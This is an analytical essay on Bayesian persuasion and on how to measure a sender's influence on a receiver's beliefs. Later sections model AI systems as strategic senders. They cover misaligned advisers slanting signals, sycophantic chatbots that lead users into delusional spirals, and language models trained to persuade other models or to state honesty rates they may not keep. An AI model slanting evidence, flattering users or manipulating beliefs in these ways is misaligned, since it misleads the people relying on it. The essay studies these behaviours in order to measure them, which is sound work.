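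Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the measure of shift and between 0.58 and 0.67 for three measures based on the speaker's statements. The result supports measuring effects on the listener as well as counting falsehoods. It is much weaker evidence that misalignment is a better measure than shift, because the gap is small for a sample of 60 and a language model estimated the listener's beliefs.

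Belief misalignment would not detect that the prosecutor's evidence is slanted. On average, the judge's belief is 0.42 away from the truth before the investigation and 0.30 away after it, so the prosecutor's score is negative, as an honest adviser's would be. If a Bayesian receiver has an accurate prior and understands the signal, no sender can get a positive score on average, because her expected distance from the truth never rises. Abdulhai and colleagues can find positive scores because they model a naive listener, who assumes that whatever the speaker states is very probably true, regardless of what he stands to gain. Their measure is good at detecting lies told to a trusting listener, but slanted evidence shown to a careful listener will score like honest information.

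With a valid measure, if we know how far a signal moves the receiver on average, we also know how far she remains from the truth on average. Frankel and Kamenica prove that the expected information in a signal, plus the expected information that full disclosure would still add, is the same for every signal. For the prosecutor's investigation, the average squared shift is 0.06 and the average remaining distance is 0.15. The figures are 0.21 and 0 for full disclosure, and 0 and 0.21 for no investigation.

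The averages hide the 30 cases out of 100 in which the judge's probability of guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.5 even though the defendant is innocent. But counting these cases measures error, which can occur without any attempt to steer the judge. Any imperfect test sometimes misleads people, even one that a neutral laboratory made as accurate as its budget allowed.

### Adding the receiver's own gain

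Another repair is to compare the change in the receiver's behaviour with what she gains from it. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) took a step in this direction with a theory that quantifies deception in terms of an actor's beliefs, actions and utility. In the courtroom, we can measure the judge's gain by the increase in correct verdicts. The prosecutor's investigation changes 60 verdicts in 100 without increasing the number that are correct, while full disclosure changes 30 and corrects all of them.

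*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves that information is valuable to a decision-maker only if it sometimes moves her belief outside the set where her default action is still optimal. For the judge, that set runs from 0 to 0.5. The prosecutor's investigation moves her belief to either 0 or 0.5, which are both in the set, so it has no value to her.

The receiver's gain is not enough by itself, since it is also zero when the prosecutor investigates nothing or when an honest test is too weak to change any verdict. We also need the change in behaviour, because only the prosecutor's investigation, among the cases in the table, combines a large change with little or no gain to the receiver.

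This pair of measures is the best repair, but it requires knowing the receiver's payoffs, which are usually harder to find out than her beliefs. Someone who disagrees with the judge and thinks convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one would say the investigation did harm.

The two numbers also don't measure the sender's motive. When Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbyist funds a fully revealing study, the politician gains as much as she could, even though the lobbyist chose the study only because it serves his clients.

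## Whose prior counts, and from what moment?

In the courtroom example, the prosecutor and the judge both put the probability of guilt at 0.3, so there is only one prior to measure from. Economists disagree about whether this common-prior assumption is justified. Without it, we have to choose whose probabilities to use when we average over the possible messages. The moment we measure from also matters, because the receiver's belief changes with every message she gets, and her belief before the evidence may differ from what she would have believed without the sender.

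### The common-prior assumption

The game theorist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Two people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for disagreeing, so they must have started from the same prior.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves a consequence of this view. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The proof takes the set of all states consistent with this common knowledge. Whatever the first person might have learned within that set, her probability for the event is *q*₁, so the event's average probability over the set is also *q*₁. The same argument for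 the second person gives *q*₂. Both averages come from the same prior over the same set, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. The one who sees heads puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

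People often still disagree after comparing opinions. Aumann accepts that this might count against Harsanyi's view but doesn't think it settles the matter, since people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people simply have different utilities but not that they simply have different probabilities. One common answer is that a modeller who could choose everyone's priors freely could explain anything. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, replies that modellers already choose utilities just as freely. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also denies that dropping the common prior assumption allows any outcome.

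Another dispute is whether the prior was ever anyone's belief. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, distinguishes two readings of the models Aumann uses. In the first, people held the prior at an earlier time. In the second, the model describes only people's current beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and the prior is a notational device. Gul argues that an assumption about priors is meaningless on the second reading. Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, as in many axiomatic arguments. According to Hédoin, this defence is close to a tautology because it assumes that only information can make probabilities differ, which is the common-prior assumption itself.

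Measuring influence requires Gul's first reading, because a person can be moved only from a belief she actually held. The judge held a belief just before the prosecutor presented the evidence, and someone could have asked her what it was. That belief can serve as a baseline whether or not the prosecutor shared it.

### When the sender disagrees with the receiver

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, drop the common prior but keep the rest of the model. The sender and the receiver know that they disagree about the state, and they agree on how likely each message is in each state. Each person's posteriors still average to that person's prior when weighted by the probabilities that person assigns to the messages. But the receiver's average posterior, calculated with the sender's probabilities, need not equal the receiver's prior.

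Suppose the judge still puts the probability of guilt at 0.3, but the prosecutor puts it at 0.6. The prosecutor runs the same investigation as before, which returns the message "guilty" for every guilty defendant and 3/7 of innocent ones. She expects that message 60 percent of the time, and he expects it 77 percent of the time. The message raises her belief in guilt to 0.5 and the other message lowers it to zero, so her average posterior is 0.3 under her prior and 0.39 under his. If he revealed the truth instead, he would expect her average belief to rise to 0.6. A sender who thinks the receiver is too sceptical can therefore expect honest evidence to move her belief toward his on average, while she expects no average change.

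The disagreement does not give the sender new kinds of influence. Alonso and Câmara show that the receiver's posterior can be calculated from the sender's posterior and the two priors, without knowing which signal produced it. With two states, the ratio between their odds never changes unless the evidence rules out one state. The prosecutor's odds of guilt start at 3.5 times the judge's. After the message "guilty", the prosecutor's odds are 7 to 2 and the judge's are even, so the ratio is still 3.5.

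A sender can also exploit disagreement when the receiver thinks better of the project than the sender does. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives the three levels probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so his initial effort is 1.7. The politician expects a benefit of only 1.1, so she expects a test that revealed the exact benefit to lower his effort to 1.1 on average. She does better with a pilot study that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5, and if not, it rises to 1.83. She gives the second result a probability of 0.9, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. He gives it a probability of 0.6, so he expects an average of 1.7, the same as his initial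 effort.

Whether the pilot study raises effort on average therefore depends on whose probabilities we use. An outside observer who wants to know what such studies do in practice should use the true frequencies of the three levels rather than either set of probabilities. The receiver's prior determines her starting point and how she responds to each message, while the true frequencies determine how often each message arrives.

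The same separation helps in judging whether the receiver is better off. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, study a company that cares only whether a project is profitable and a consultant who cares only whether it is sustainable. The company knows how common each property is but wrongly treats them as unrelated, and so underestimates how often sustainable projects are profitable. The consultant therefore has to make her recommendation to go ahead a better guide to profit, or the company will ignore it. Calculated with the correct prior, the company makes the right decision 75.8 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if it had held that prior itself. Senkov and Kerman find that wrongly treating the properties as unrelated helps the receiver exactly when it makes her underestimate how often her interests and the sender's coincide. A mistaken prior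 can also harm the receiver, as it did the judge who started at 0.3 when only 10 percent of defendants were guilty.

### When the sender does not know the prior

Prosecutors often collect evidence before they know which judge will hear the case. *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) models a sender who knows only that the receiver's prior gives each state at least some minimum probability. The sender evaluates each signal under whichever of these possible priors is worst for him.

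With two states, this makes him plan for the most sceptical judge. Suppose he knows only that her prior for guilt is at least 0.2. To be sure of persuading her, he can incriminate at most a quarter of the innocent, because the probability of guilt, 0.2, must be at least 0.8 times that share. If her prior is in fact 0.3, and accurate, she convicts 47.5 percent of defendants instead of 60 percent and reaches the right verdict in 82.5 percent of cases instead of 70 percent. Kosterina proves that the receiver always prefers a sender who is ignorant in this way to one who knows her prior. But more ignorance is not always better for her. When there are many degrees of guilt, the sender hedges by seeking convictions across more of them, with a lower chance of success in each. Completely innocent defendants can then face a risk of conviction that they would not face if he knew her prior.

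Someone measuring influence doesn't know the prior either, and past behaviour may not reveal it. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers a sender who sees how a population with the receiver's preferences acted, but not what evidence they had. The sender treats every prior that could explain those actions as possible. In the courtroom example, suppose judges convicted 60 percent of defendants after seeing unknown evidence. Their posteriors were at least 0.5 in those cases and below 0.5 in the rest, so an accurate prior could lie anywhere from 0.3 to just under 0.8. The records therefore don't show whether the evidence raised or lowered the conviction rate. If the prior was 0.3, the judges would have acquitted everyone without the evidence, so it raised the rate from zero to 60 percent. If the prior was 0.7, they would have convicted everyone, so the evidence lowered the rate from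 100 percent to 60 percent.

### What she would otherwise have believed

Suppose a person assigns a claim a probability of 0.3. She is about to read a news story that would raise that probability to 0.8 with probability 3/8 and lower it to zero otherwise, so her expected belief after reading equals her prior, as it should be. An assistant that manages her reading withholds the story regardless of its content. She never learns that the story existed, so her belief stays at 0.3.

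Her distance from the prior is zero. The counterfactual baseline is the belief she would have held without the assistant, which would have been either 0.5 higher, with probability 3/8, or 0.3 lower, with probability 5/8. Her expected distance from that baseline is 3/8 × 0.5 + 5/8 × 0.3 = 0.375. The table compares the two baselines for three things the assistant might do, assuming her prior is accurate.

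| What the assistant does | Expected distance from her prior | Expected distance from what she would have believed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the story from her | 0 | 0.375 |
| Lets the story through | 0.375 | 0 |
| Tells her the truth and proves it | 0.42 | 0.12 |

The assistant that hides the story has no influence on her beliefs if influence is measured from the prior. But if she must decide whether to act on the claim, and both kinds of error are equally bad, hiding the story lowers her chance of being right from 92.5 percent to 70 percent.

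The counterfactual baseline is harder to measure because nobody can observe what this person would have believed without the story. Experimenters usually estimate it from a control group, but comparing group averages would miss the effect here, since the average belief is 0.3 with or without the story.

In the standard model, the receiver's prior is also the belief she would hold without the sender, because he controls all the evidence. Kosterina thinks the assumption that he controls all the evidence fits a jury, which is not allowed to consider anything from outside the trial, but not a consumer, who can ask her friends about a product.

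*Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) studies a prosecutor who knows the judge's prior but not what else she may learn. The defendant is innocent with probability 1/2 and guilty of a misdemeanour or a felony with probability 1/4 each. The judge convicts if she puts the probability of guilt at 2/3 or more, and she gives a longer sentence the more likely a felony is. The standard solution incriminates all the guilty and half the innocent, so the judge believes an incriminated defendant is guilty with probability exactly 2/3. But she might then call a witness who is hostile to the prosecutor. By occasionally proving a felony and otherwise saying nothing, the witness could leave her belief just under 2/3 in almost every case, so that she acquits. The prosecutor guards against this by clearing every innocent defendant and staying vague only about how serious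 the offence was.

The witness also changes what we should count as the prosecutor's influence. If the witness would have told the judge the whole truth anyway, the judge ends up certain whatever the prosecutor does. The judge's final belief is then always 0.5 away from her prior, but the prosecutor causes none of that distance.

### A baseline that moves

The posterior after one message becomes the prior for the next, so measuring each message's influence separately can miss a large total shift. Suppose a person talks to an assistant ten times, and each conversation raises her belief in a claim by 0.05, taking it from 0.3 to 0.8. If we measure each conversation from the belief she held when it began, we never find a shift larger than 0.05.

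Squaring the shifts makes this worse. Ten squared shifts of 0.05 add up to 0.025, whereas the square of the whole shift of 0.5 is 0.25. For a Bayesian, the two figures are equal on average, as they were for the judge who saw the investigation and then learned the truth, but they differ on a single path that keeps moving in the same direction.

A Bayesian could not have predicted this drift in her own belief. Bayes plausibility requires her expected final belief to equal her current belief, which was 0.3 at the start. If she had been sure then that she would end at 0.8, her belief should already have been 0.8.

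Her belief can still drift by chance. Suppose each conversation either raises it by 0.05 or refutes the claim and takes it to zero. The first rise then has a probability of 0.3/0.35, the second 0.35/0.4, and so on. The ten fractions multiply to 0.3/0.8, so she reaches 0.8 with probability 3/8. A single person's steady climb is therefore weak evidence that something has gone wrong. If nearly everyone who starts at 0.3 climbs to 0.8, either their priors were inaccurate or they are not updating correctly on the evidence. Inaccurate priors can be an innocent explanation, since people who underrate a true claim will tend to move towards it as they learn.

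Someone else can predict the drift in her belief if he has a different prior or knows more than she does, like the prosecutor who thought guilt more likely than the judge did. But by Aumann's theorem, if the two share a prior and his forecast becomes common knowledge between them, they cannot keep disagreeing about the claim, so she cannot stay at 0.3 while he expects her to reach 0.8.

We could avoid the moving baseline by measuring everything from her belief before the first conversation. But over ten weeks she also reads the news and talks to friends, and we would attribute any changes they cause in her belief to the assistant. The longer the period, the more we need to estimate what she would have believed without the assistant.

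### Baselines for AI systems

For an AI system, "without it" can mean several things. The simplest is that the system does not exist, but then we must assume what the user would have done instead, such as searching the web, asking a friend or using a competing assistant. Suppose two assistants would each hide the same news story from her. If we compare each assistant with a world in which she uses the other, neither has any influence, although she would have read the story if neither had existed.

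Designers can instead compare the system with a reference policy, a specified alternative way of choosing what to show people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to users' preferences rather than their beliefs. They trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how recommenders that had not yet been deployed would change users' preferences. They then penalised recommenders for causing shifts outside a set treated as safe, such as the shifts that would happen without the system's interference. In simulations, recommenders trained with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged.

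A reference policy allows for the effects of other sources and ordinary change over time, because it doesn't assume the user would otherwise have stayed at her prior. But it requires a model that can predict how people respond to a policy they have never experienced, and Carroll and colleagues tested theirs on simulated users. Someone must also decide which shifts are acceptable. In the news example, if the reference policy shows the story with probability *r*, the assistant that hides it has an expected influence of 0.375*r*. A company would measure no influence if it chose last year's version of its product as the reference and that version also hid the story. Randomly chosen content isn't a neutral reference either, because what users see then depends on what publishers have put into the pool.

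In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and other colleagues later compared eight ways of defining an AI system's goal when the system can change what its users want. They found that each either allowed influence that users would not want or made the system too cautious to be useful.

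## Does the model describe an AI system advising a person?

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have modeled an AI system as the sender and its user as the receiver. The model fits the system's information advantage well, but it also assumes that the receiver knows how the sender chooses what to say, which fits AI users poorly. The limits on how a sender can change the receiver's beliefs depend on that assumption.

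### How well the assumptions fit

An AI system has usually been trained on far more text than its user has read, so it has information that she lacks. It doesn't need to know the truth, just as the prosecutor doesn't need to know whether the defendant is guilty. The user also has private information, such as her symptoms or her budget, which the standard model leaves out but versions with a two-way conversation include.

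*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's fixed weights as its commitment. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they act as a rule that determines how likely the model is to give each reply at each point in a conversation. Training is expensive, so a provider deploys one set of weights to many users and keeps it for some time. The system cannot depart from the rule to suit a particular case, which is half of what commitment requires.

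The model also assumes that the receiver knows the rule. A user cannot work out from an AI system's weights how often it will slant its advice towards a sponsor's product. Collina and colleagues suggest that she learns the rule indirectly, from which product she is using and how it has answered her and other people before. But past answers show her only how often the system recommended something. To learn how often the recommendation was right, she has to find out the truth afterwards, and often she never does. Collina and colleagues also expect fixed weights to be a less accurate description of AI systems as the systems keep more memory between sessions.

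The assumption of a stable goal is another weak point. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the defendant did, but a chatbot may have no fixed conclusion to promote. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users tend to rate agreement highly. This leads to sycophancy, a bias towards agreeing with whatever the user has just said, so the conclusion a sycophantic chatbot promotes changes with the user's opinion.

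Real conversations also involve many messages, whereas the sender in the standard model sends only one. This difference matters less, because the limit on raising a false belief holds for a conversation of any length, provided the listener knows how the speaker chooses what to tell her.

Chatbots also state falsehoods, which the standard sender cannot do. A user who knows how often this happens can allow for it, as she would for the error rate of a test. Suppose a chatbot confirms every true claim and 10 percent of false ones. A user who starts at even odds and knows these rates becomes 91 percent confident in a claim when the chatbot confirms it. If she wrongly thinks it confirms only 1 percent of false claims, she becomes 99 percent confident, which is too high.

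### What a misaligned adviser leaves the user

If we grant all the assumptions, we can ask how much a user can still gain from an adviser with different aims. Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study this question in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*. In their model, the state is a string of *n* bits, each 0 or 1, like the answers to *n* yes-or-no questions. The user guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI system sees the whole string and scores a point for each bit the user guesses to be 1, whether or not the guess is correct. It commits to a signal, and the user knows which one.

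Their baseline is her expected score on her prior alone. If bit *i* is 1 with probability *pᵢ*, this is

R₀ = Σ max(*pᵢ*, 1 − *pᵢ*)

They compare it with R_max, her expected score under the signal that is best for the system. If several signals are equally good for the system, R_max takes the one that is best for her. They prove that

R_max ≤ (*n* + R₀)/2

Full disclosure would raise her score from R₀ to *n*, so this adviser gives her at most half the improvement an honest one could. She expects to get at least half the bits right using only her prior, so R_max is also at most 3/2 times R₀. With ten questions at even odds, she would expect 5 correct answers alone, 10 with full disclosure, and no more than 7.5 with this adviser.

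The proof bounds the sum of the user's and the system's scores. On each bit, they earn at most 1 point between them if the bit is 0 and at most 2 if it is 1. Their expected total is therefore at most *n* plus the expected number of ones, so a higher expected score for the system lowers the upper bound on the user's expected score.

The system can guarantee itself a high score by drawing a decoy string at random from the prior and showing her both strings without revealing which is real. Each is equally likely to be real, so she is willing to guess 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1. For a bit with probability *p*, this happens with probability 2*p* − *p*². That is at least halfway between *p*, which the system would get from full disclosure, and the smaller of 1 and 2*p*, which is the most it could get from that bit. The system's best signal does at least as well as the decoy, and subtracting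 its score from the total gives the ceiling.

The user gains nothing if the bits are independent, because the system can then treat each bit as a separate trial and run the prosecutor's investigation on it. That investigation helps her no more than it helped the judge. If the bits are nearly independent, meaning that every string is at least 1 − *η* times as likely as it would be under independence, she gains at most *ηn*.

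Correlation can help the user, because a message that suits one bit may reveal too much about another. Yachbes and Tardos give a six-bit example with six possible strings. Five bits have a probability of one half and the other has 0.4, so R₀ is 3.1. The system's highest possible score is 5, and one signal that achieves it gives the user 3.9. Her score rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26. The largest possible factor is between this and 3/2, but nobody has determined it.

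The user's gain in this example depends on the system choosing, among the signals that are equally good for itself, the one that helps her most. Five bits are exactly at even odds, and in the model she breaks ties in the system's favour, so the system gets its maximum of 5 even if it tells her nothing. She is guaranteed only that a known signal will not lower her expected score below R₀.

### Competition between advisers

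Collina and colleagues ask whether several misaligned advisers can do together what none would do alone. They measure the user's result against what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her, rather than against her prior. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' interests comes close to hers. If adviser *i* gets Uᵢ(*a*, *y*) when she takes action *a* in state *y*, and she gets *u*(*a*, *y*), there must be weights *wᵢ* that are not negative and sum to one, and a constant *c*, such that

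| Σ *wᵢ*Uᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) | ≤ ε for every action and state

Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults several medical AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each system's utility rewards both patient recovery and prescriptions of its sponsor's drug. If a prescription for one company is a loss for the others, the biases cancel when the utilities are averaged, leaving the doctor's own goal. In mathematical terms, the doctor's utility lies approximately in the convex hull of the systems' utilities.

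The result concerns Nash equilibria, in which no adviser can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. If a perfectly aligned adviser could teach the user her best action, then in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with that adviser. The proof is based on one adviser switching to the aligned policy. The user would then learn her best action, and the outcome would be the same whichever adviser had switched. In equilibrium no adviser gains from switching, so the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs would not rise. That average is within ε of the user's own payoff, up to a constant, so her payoff would rise by at most 2ε.

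Two variants relax the condition that an aligned adviser could teach her exactly what to do. In one, she reports her beliefs honestly in each round and picks better actions with higher probability instead of always picking the best. Her result is still close to the best possible if her information and the advisers' largely overlap, though the bound includes several error terms. In the other, she tests all the advisers and uses only the one that helps her most. The 2ε guarantee then needs no assumption about the information, because she would choose an adviser that switched to the aligned policy.

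The guarantee requires each adviser to anticipate the others, so merely consulting several is not enough. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who gets 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and who thinks guilt has a probability of 2/3. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer have payoffs that sum exactly to hers, so ε is zero. If each plans as though he were the only adviser, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the lawyer gets all the innocent and half the guilty acquitted. The judge's expected payoff is then 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. She would also get 5/3 by convicting everyone on her prior, so the two opposed advisers have not improved her expected payoff.

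The condition on interests is easier to test than the equilibrium. Collina and colleagues generated 100 "advisers" by rewording one prompt to a language model, and tried to reproduce a target set of judgements with weighted combinations of their answers. The best combination had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single adviser on ethical questions, and between 71 and 75 percent less on film ratings. A simple average did worse than the best single adviser on the films. A good combination can therefore exist, but the theorems require a small error for every action and state, which a small average error does not ensure.

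A bias that all providers share would not cancel out in any weighted average. If every provider earns more when users talk longer, and users talk longer to chatbots that agree with them, competition does not protect users from sycophancy.

### A model of a sycophantic chatbot

Journalists and support groups have described chatbot users who became certain of outlandish things over long conversations. One was an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model of how this could happen. A user is unsure which of two answers to a question is true, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

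1. She states an opinion, choosing each answer with the probability she currently gives it.
2. The bot privately draws two data points, each of which favours the true answer with probability 3/5.
3. The bot reports one data point. With probability *π* it picks the report that best supports what she just said, and otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates by Bayes' rule, using her own idea of how the bot picks its reports.

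The bot has no view about the question, and any lasting conviction comes from the feedback between the user's opinions and the bot's replies. Chandra and colleagues started the user at even odds and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of *π* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user reached 99 percent confidence in the false answer.

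The model has two kinds of bot and two kinds of user. A fabricating bot can invent a data point to please the user, while a factual bot can only choose between two real data points. A naive user thinks the bot is never sycophantic (*π* = 0). An informed user knows how a sycophantic bot works but not how often the bot behaves that way (*π*). She starts with every value of *π* equally likely and learns about *π* and the question together.

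With a naive user and a fabricating bot, the rate of spirals rose with *π* and reached one half when the bot always validated her. Even at a *π* of 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial bot. A bot that invented data at random, regardless of her opinion, caused fewer spirals at every *π* above zero, so agreeing with the user does harm beyond that of false data alone. The factual bot caused fewer spirals than the fabricating bot, but its rate also rose with *π*.

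The informed user did much better. With a fabricating bot, her rate was significantly above the impartial baseline for *π* between 0.1 and 0.5 and declined from 0.6 onwards, where she could quickly detect the sycophancy. With a factual bot, her rate rose with *π* and was significantly above the baseline from 0.2 onwards. The factual bot misled her more often than the fabricating one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths are harder to detect statistically than fabrications.

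*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) shows that sycophancy was common in real cases. The study collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. A language model labeled more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages as showing markers of sycophancy. The sample has no unharmed users for comparison, so it cannot show that sycophancy caused the delusions.

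### Are these users ideal Bayesians?

Half of the naive users with a fully sycophantic bot reach 99 percent confidence in a falsehood, while Ville's limit is 1 in 99 for a Bayesian who starts at even odds. The limit does not cover naive users because they apply Bayes' rule to a false model of the bot.

The naive user thinks every report is a fair draw, so each one multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. Her confidence in the falsehood passes 99 percent when reports for it outnumber reports for the truth by 12. The table gives the probability that this ever happens, which measures how badly the limit fails. Chandra and colleagues do not report these figures. We calculated them by solving their model for a conversation with no time limit, so the rates over 100 rounds would be no higher.

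| How often the bot validates her | Fabricating bot | Factual bot |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half the time | 31% | 6% |
| Always | 50% | 15% |

The limit of 1.01 percent holds only in the top row, where her model of the bot is correct.

For the informed user, the limit should hold, but only on average over the values of *π* she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues do not make this calculation either. She starts with every *π* equally likely, so her rate of spirals averaged over all values from 0 to 1 can be at most 1.01 percent. The rate can be higher for some values if it is lower for others. For example, it could average up to 2.5 percent between 0.1 and 0.5 if it were zero everywhere else. With the factual bot, the rate can be at most 2 percent at a *π* of 0.5 if it never falls as *π* rises.

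The results Chandra and colleagues describe are compatible with this. They found much lower rates for informed users than for naive ones, and an excess over the baseline only for some values of *π*. A full check would average their simulated rates over all values of *π* and compare the result with 1.01 percent.

We can calculate the informed user's belief directly when a fabricating bot always agrees. After 12 replies in favour of a claim, the naive user is 99.2 percent sure of it. The informed user never goes above 60 percent, however many replies she gets, because she would expect a fully sycophantic bot to keep agreeing whether or not the claim is true. Her rate of spirals at a *π* of 1 is therefore zero.

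A factual bot still gives her some information even if it validates her whenever it can. When she voices a claim, it finds a supporting data point 84 percent of the time if the claim is true and 64 percent of the time if it is false. So she has reason to keep listening even if she knows exactly what the bot is doing. But anyone who learns from imperfect evidence will sometimes be misled by chance, which may partly explain why the factual bot misleads her more often than the fabricating one.

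Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to the judge, whom the prosecutor can influence even though she knows his strategy. But the judge knows the exact probabilities of each message, while the informed user has to guess *π*. If the user knew *π*, the limit of 1 in 99 would hold for every bot separately. In this model, users who knew the measured sycophancy rate of each product would have a guarantee that a general warning cannot give them. The remaining risk could still affect many people. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people.

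The results also depend heavily on the even starting odds. Suppose a naive user gives the false claim a probability of only 10 percent. With a fabricating bot that validates her half the time, her chance of ever reaching 99 percent confidence in the claim falls from 31 percent to about 0.3 percent. If the bot always validates her, the chance falls from 50 percent to about 0.02 percent, which is lower than the 0.1 percent for an impartial bot, because at first she voices doubts nine times out of ten and the bot agrees with those too. Chandra and colleagues report that a higher prior on the truth lowers all the rates without changing how the conditions compare, but the comparison cannot stay the same for every prior. Their model explains how a sycophantic bot can entrench an opinion that the user already half holds, but not how someone comes to believe a claim she would at first have thought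 absurd.

### Language models as strategic senders

In these models, the AI system performs its role perfectly. Researchers have tested whether actual language models can do so, mostly by having them persuade other language models. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used 475 claims from four collections of arguments and debates. A sender model tried to increase a receiver model's support for each claim, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The paper measured the gain from the receiver's stance before the first message, so its baseline is the prior.

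Seven sender models' average gains against the receiver Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.01 to 0.23 points after one round and from 0.23 to 1.27 points after three. DeepSeek-R1 did best both times. Cheng and You also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, rewarding it for persuading the receiver. The table shows some of the gains after three rounds.

| Sender | Receiver: Llama-3.1-8B | Receiver: Qwen2.5-7B | Receiver: Mistral-7B |
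|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 0.21 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B after training | 0.38 | 0.86 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 1.81 |

Training made the small model more persuasive with all three receivers, although it was trained only against Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of receiver mattered at least as much as the choice of sender. The untrained small model shifted Mistral-7B's beliefs more than DeepSeek-R1 shifted Llama-3.1-8B's.

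Some of these gains are too large for Bayesian persuasion to explain. A Bayesian receiver's expected score should not change on average. If she rounds it to the nearest whole number, her report can be half a point too low before the conversation and half a point too high afterwards, so her average reported gain can be at most 1. Gains of 1.27 and 1.81 suggest that the receivers' priors were systematically too low, or that they did not allow for a sender who would argue for the claim whether or not it was true. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 of the conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the receiver's updates were reasonable in direction and size. But updates can each look reasonable and still favour the sender too much on average.

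The senders in that experiment also never committed to a signal. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to supply that commitment inside the conversation by having the persuader tell the listener how likely it is to be honest. A car seller might say that if the car is bad, he has an 80 percent chance of lying about it and a 20 percent chance of admitting it. The listener can then use these numbers to judge his claim that the car is good.

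He and colleagues tested eight persuader models on 100 scenarios, with five language models as listeners, and counted how often the listener accepted the proposal. When both sides had the listener's prior and payoffs, GPT-5 succeeded 98 percent of the time with a version of Bayesian persuasion that set out the calculation, 86 percent with a version in everyday language, and 63 percent with a simple appeal to the listener's preferences. When both sides had to infer the prior and payoffs from the story, the everyday version did best, at 96 percent against 83 percent for the simple appeal. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did no better with the explicit calculation than with the simple appeal (51 against 55 percent). After training on about 1,700 successful dialogues, it reached 95 percent with the calculation.

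These success rates show how one style of persuasion compares with another, not what the listeners would have done on their priors alone. A Bayesian who would otherwise refuse can accept 98 percent of the time only if her prior is at least 98 percent of the probability she needs to accept. The persuader also does not have to keep to its stated honesty rate. A seller who admits to lying about 80 percent of bad cars may lie about all of them, in which case a listener who believes the figure will trust him too much.

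## What baseline do experiments on AI persuasion use?

Researchers who study AI persuasion usually ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation, so they record something like a prior. But they mostly calculate the effect by comparison with a control group, which shows what people would have said without the persuasion. This counterfactual baseline is well suited to testing whether AI changes opinions. Researchers still need the prior to test whether people update as Bayes' rule requires.

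### Before-and-after designs and control groups

In a before-and-after design, the baseline is each participant's stated prior, and the effect is the average change from it. Cheng and You measured persuasion between language models this way. But answers can change for reasons other than persuasion. A participant may think harder the second time, or may have answered carelessly the first time. This matters most when researchers select participants by their first answer. Some who report strong opposition hold a milder view and happened to answer too low, so their second answers will be higher on average even if nobody argues with them.

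In a control-group design, researchers randomly assign some participants to have no persuasive conversation, then compare the two groups' final answers. Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 62 among people who talk to a persuasive AI, and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The before-and-after change is 12 points, but 2 of those points would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is 10. Random assignment makes the groups' priors equal on average, so researchers can estimate the effect without measuring priors. They still measure them because adjusting for them makes the estimate more precise. As with the hidden news story, a comparison of averages misses effects that cancel out.

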